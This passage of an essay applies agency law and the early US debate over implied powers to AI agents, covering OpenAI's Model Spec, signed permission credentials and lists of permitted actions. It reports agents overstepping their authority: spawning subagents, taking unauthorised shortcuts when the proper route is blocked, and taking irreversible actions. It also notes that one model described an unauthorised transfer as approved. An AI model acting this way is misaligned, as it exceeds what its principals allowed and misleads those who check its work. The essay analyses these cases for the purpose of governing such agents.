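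This part of modern agency law most resembles Madison's view. The bank was a new body that would do some of the government's work, and Madison thought the power to create such a body was too important to infer. The emergency exception is also narrower than Jefferson's test, which would allow any step that had become indispensable. An agent that wanted to bring in an outside contractor on Saturday night would first have to try to phone the owner.

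The rule about subagents matters for AI agents because they can easily create other agents. AutoGPT, an early agent program, could start additional agents to help with a task. Each additional agent can also go wrong, and stopping the first may not stop the rest. Kolt also asks whether an AI agent should be free to hire people, such as online workers who do small jobs for a fee.

A complete ban on unauthorised subagents would probably be too strict, though. It is quite minor for an agent to start a copy of itself for ten minutes to read a long file, if the copy gets no extra access. The old rule makes more sense when the new agent has its own money or passwords, or can keep running after the task ends.

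### Where rules for people fall short

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) adds a $100 spending limit to the delivery example. The agent may now choose a $95 service over a $75 one for a sensible reason, such as recent trouble with the post. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded the authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

That remedy compensates the principal and gives the agent a reason to be careful. It doesn't work on software, which has no money of its own and, as Desai and Riedl point out, is not aware of penalties the way a person is. Programmers could perhaps make an agent value its own money, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

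Kolt adds that penalties often address the wrong problem, because an AI agent's failures may come from incompetence rather than disloyalty. In 2025 Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop in its office. According to Desai and Riedl, the agent refused profitable offers, let people trick it into stocking tungsten cubes and sold some goods at a loss. Its job was to buy and sell, so all of these acts may have been authorised. A rule about implied powers can limit which decisions an agent may make, but it does not improve the agent's judgement within those limits.

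Desai and Riedl conclude that nobody should apply agency law directly to AI agents. They would use it to identify harms, then look for engineering that avoids them. They are more optimistic than Kolt, partly because they think software can meet some of the law's demands better than people can. For example, a programmer can require software to report what it does, while human agents have many opportunities to hide things from their principals.

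This is right about a log that a separate program keeps, but less convincing about an agent's own account of its actions. In the shortcut experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, one model described an unauthorised transfer as approved.

Desai and Riedl also rely on application programming interfaces, or APIs, through which one program sends requests to another. An agent told to buy two pints of blueberries for no more than $4 each can do so only if the shop's system accepts the order. Sellers therefore have some control over what agents do, and online commerce already has ways to handle payment and mistaken orders.

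But a seller's system mostly protects the seller. Riedl and Desai mention a real shopping agent that spent $31.43, including taxes and fees, on a dozen eggs. Presumably only the buyer had a reason to object, and the shop's software had no information about what the buyer considered a reasonable price.

Riedl and Desai say value alignment is the closest match to implied authority. Value alignment means getting an AI system to act in line with people's values when its instructions don't cover a situation. Companies train models on examples of good answers and on ratings of the models' own answers, usually to make them helpful, honest and harmless. This training also makes models better at inferring what a request leaves unstated. But Riedl and Desai warn that the right inference can change with circumstances. "Buy eggs" normally implies buying them at the best price, but after an outbreak of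 bird flu even the best price may be so high that the user would rather not buy any.

They also think this training leaves out loyalty. Suppose a user asks for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase would pass Hamilton's test of means and ends because it gets the user the item within the limit. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Natelson thought the word "proper" in the Constitution referred to duties of this kind, and the example shows why a test of usefulness needs a second condition.

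Kolt, on the other hand, worries about agents that are too loyal. An agent running an online business might discriminate unfairly on price, or buy goods whose production badly damages the environment, because that suits its user. He wants agents to consider a wider range of interests. Desai and Riedl reply that balancing many groups' interests can lead to paralysis unless somebody ranks them. They have a point, but an agent could deal with many of Kolt's examples without such balancing, by avoiding obvious harm to outsiders.

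### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, supplies a ranking. The version of 27 October 2025 puts instructions at five levels:

- Root rules come from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. Most of them are prohibitions.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or groups of users.
- Developer instructions come from the businesses and programmers who build products on the model.
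- User instructions come from the person using the product.
- Guidelines are defaults that give way to any of the others, even by implication.

Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. OpenAI changed the document in August 2026 but did not mention this ranking in its summary of the changes (*Model Release Notes*, 2026).

OpenAI's Model Spec does not discuss Jefferson, Hamilton or the bank, so the comparison with their tests is an outside reader's, but some of the similarities are close. Subject to its root rules, the Model Spec "explicitly delegates all remaining power" to the system, the developer and the user, much as the Tenth Amendment reserves the remaining powers to the states or the people. None of the remaining power goes to the model, so a model cannot treat a gap in the rules as authority of its own.

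The document also distinguishes between express and implied permission. Users must override some defaults explicitly, but they can override guidelines by implication. For instance, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implies permission to swear. Madison similarly wanted explicit words for some powers and left others to inference. But OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to give users more freedom, which makes implied permission the normal case.

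Marshall required a means to fit the "letter and spirit" of the Constitution, and OpenAI uses the same phrase about instructions. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should disregard an instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of one with higher authority. Marshall never said where to find the spirit of the Constitution. OpenAI's version is somewhat more definite because it refers to the purpose behind a specific instruction.

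For tasks that involve taking action, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects. The instruction to fill in details is much like Randolph's rule about the details of a power, but his test did not address side effects. Jefferson came nearest to doing so in 1791, when he objected to overriding state property laws for a small gain in convenience.

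An example from OpenAI shows why a test of means and ends needs this addition. A user says "clean up my desktop", and the assistant deletes all the files. Deletion is a direct and effective way to clean the desktop, so under Marshall's test it is plainly adapted to a legitimate end. Only his reference to the spirit of the instruction would rule it out. OpenAI wants the model to notice which actions depend on a guess about what the user meant, and to ask where appropriate.

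OpenAI also asks for extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. This only partly overlaps with Madison's concern about important powers, since an email is usually trivial even though it can't be reversed. Renting a thousand servers is a serious step, but the agent could cancel them the next day, so developers also need a separate rule about size, such as a spending limit.

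If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Jefferson gave Washington nearly the opposite advice, telling him to sign the bank bill if the arguments were evenly balanced. The difference is reasonable because both houses of Congress had already debated and passed the bill, while nobody has debated an AI agent's plan.

Another of OpenAI's rules could help limit a chain of means. Messages the assistant has written carry no authority, and the model should not let them influence how it reads higher-level principles. Suppose the agent looking after the shop's website writes a plan that includes getting administrator rights. The plan is not an instruction, so the agent cannot treat getting those rights as a new end and look for means to it. It has to justify each step by the owner's request. Justice Thomas took a similar position in *Comstock*, arguing that every law must directly help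 carry out a listed power.

Even with the rule, an agent may reason badly about what the owner's request covers. A written rule also does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that its models did not yet fully follow it.

### Lists of permitted actions

A technical barrier does not depend on the agent's judgment in the same way. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) consider an agent booking a flight. The user could put a credit card number in the instructions and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but that limit would hold only if the agent behaved reliably and nobody tricked it. The researchers prefer to have the booking service store the card and enforce the limit, so that an order above it fails whatever the agent does.

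The paper proposes that the user issue a cryptographically signed digital credential that identifies the user and the agent and lists what the agent may do. A website checks the credential before it acts on the agent's request. The design builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard people already use when they let an app read their calendar. A user could issue one credential for work and another for private life, and a service would refuse to let the agent use work documents to fill in a personal form. The paper also outlines how to turn permissions written in ordinary language into precise access rules.

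A credential can also list the agent's abilities for the website. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The agent can only read text, so it makes a recommendation without considering a video assessment. If a credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have requested that a person watch the video.

A list of this kind resembles the Articles of Confederation, which gave Congress only the powers "expressly delegated" to it. The list's great advantage is that the agent does not have to interpret anything. Even if the agent finds an ingenious argument that a $50,000 purchase serves the sale, the payment will fail.

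A list of permitted actions also has the disadvantage Congress faced under the Articles. Suppose the shop's owner lets the agent only restart servers and rent new ones. On Saturday the site's security certificate expires, and browsers start warning customers away. Renewing it would take a minute and might cost nothing, but the owner didn't think to list it, so the site is useless until the owner wakes up. Randolph's test or section 2.02 would easily have allowed the renewal. A list blocks more work when its author predicts the task badly, and people delegate many tasks because they can't predict what the tasks will require.

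The owner can reduce this burden by listing kinds of action instead of single actions, which makes the list less strict, or by letting the agent request missing permissions, which takes up more of the owner's time. An owner who loses patience may give the agent an administrator's account, which is worse than having no list, because the agent can then do almost anything.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents took far more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked. A list that blocks the proper route but leaves an improper one open might also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent.

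Even a well-designed list controls what an agent can do, not why it does it. An agent with permission to spend $2,000 on servers could spend it on servers for somebody else's project. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's remark that an agent is allowed to use a power for a narrower range of purposes than it is able to. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Law at the Speed of AI*, that access controls can fix which resources an agent reaches but do not settle the legal authority under which it acts. So a list probably works best as an outer boundary. Inside it, the agent still needs something like section 2.02 to decide whether a permitted action serves the task.

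### When an agent goes too far

Reports of agents buying expensive eggs show that agents sometimes exceed what their users want, but not how often. The shortcut experiments, in which most models rarely overstepped, give a better idea. Models took fewer shortcuts after being reminded of the policy. That is encouraging for written rules, because a reminder doesn't technically prevent an agent from taking a shortcut, but it also suggests that having a policy was not enough by itself.

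When an AI agent exceeds its authority, whoever deployed it is likely to bear the loss. Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a passenger a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline denied it could be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". A Canadian tribunal rejected that defence in 2024. Air Canada could not recover the money from its chatbot, as an employer sometimes can from a human agent whose mistake it has paid for.

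Blycha and colleagues think this gives companies a duty to set limits in advance. They point to published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. A company that deploys an agent therefore ought to know that such harm can happen, even if it cannot predict what form. In their view, a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its agent behaved unpredictably, because unpredictability is part of the risk it accepted. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority.

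That seems right for agents that can do serious damage, though it would be excessive for one that only sorts a user's photographs. A court may soon also consider how much developers owe the public. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. The state alleges OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.
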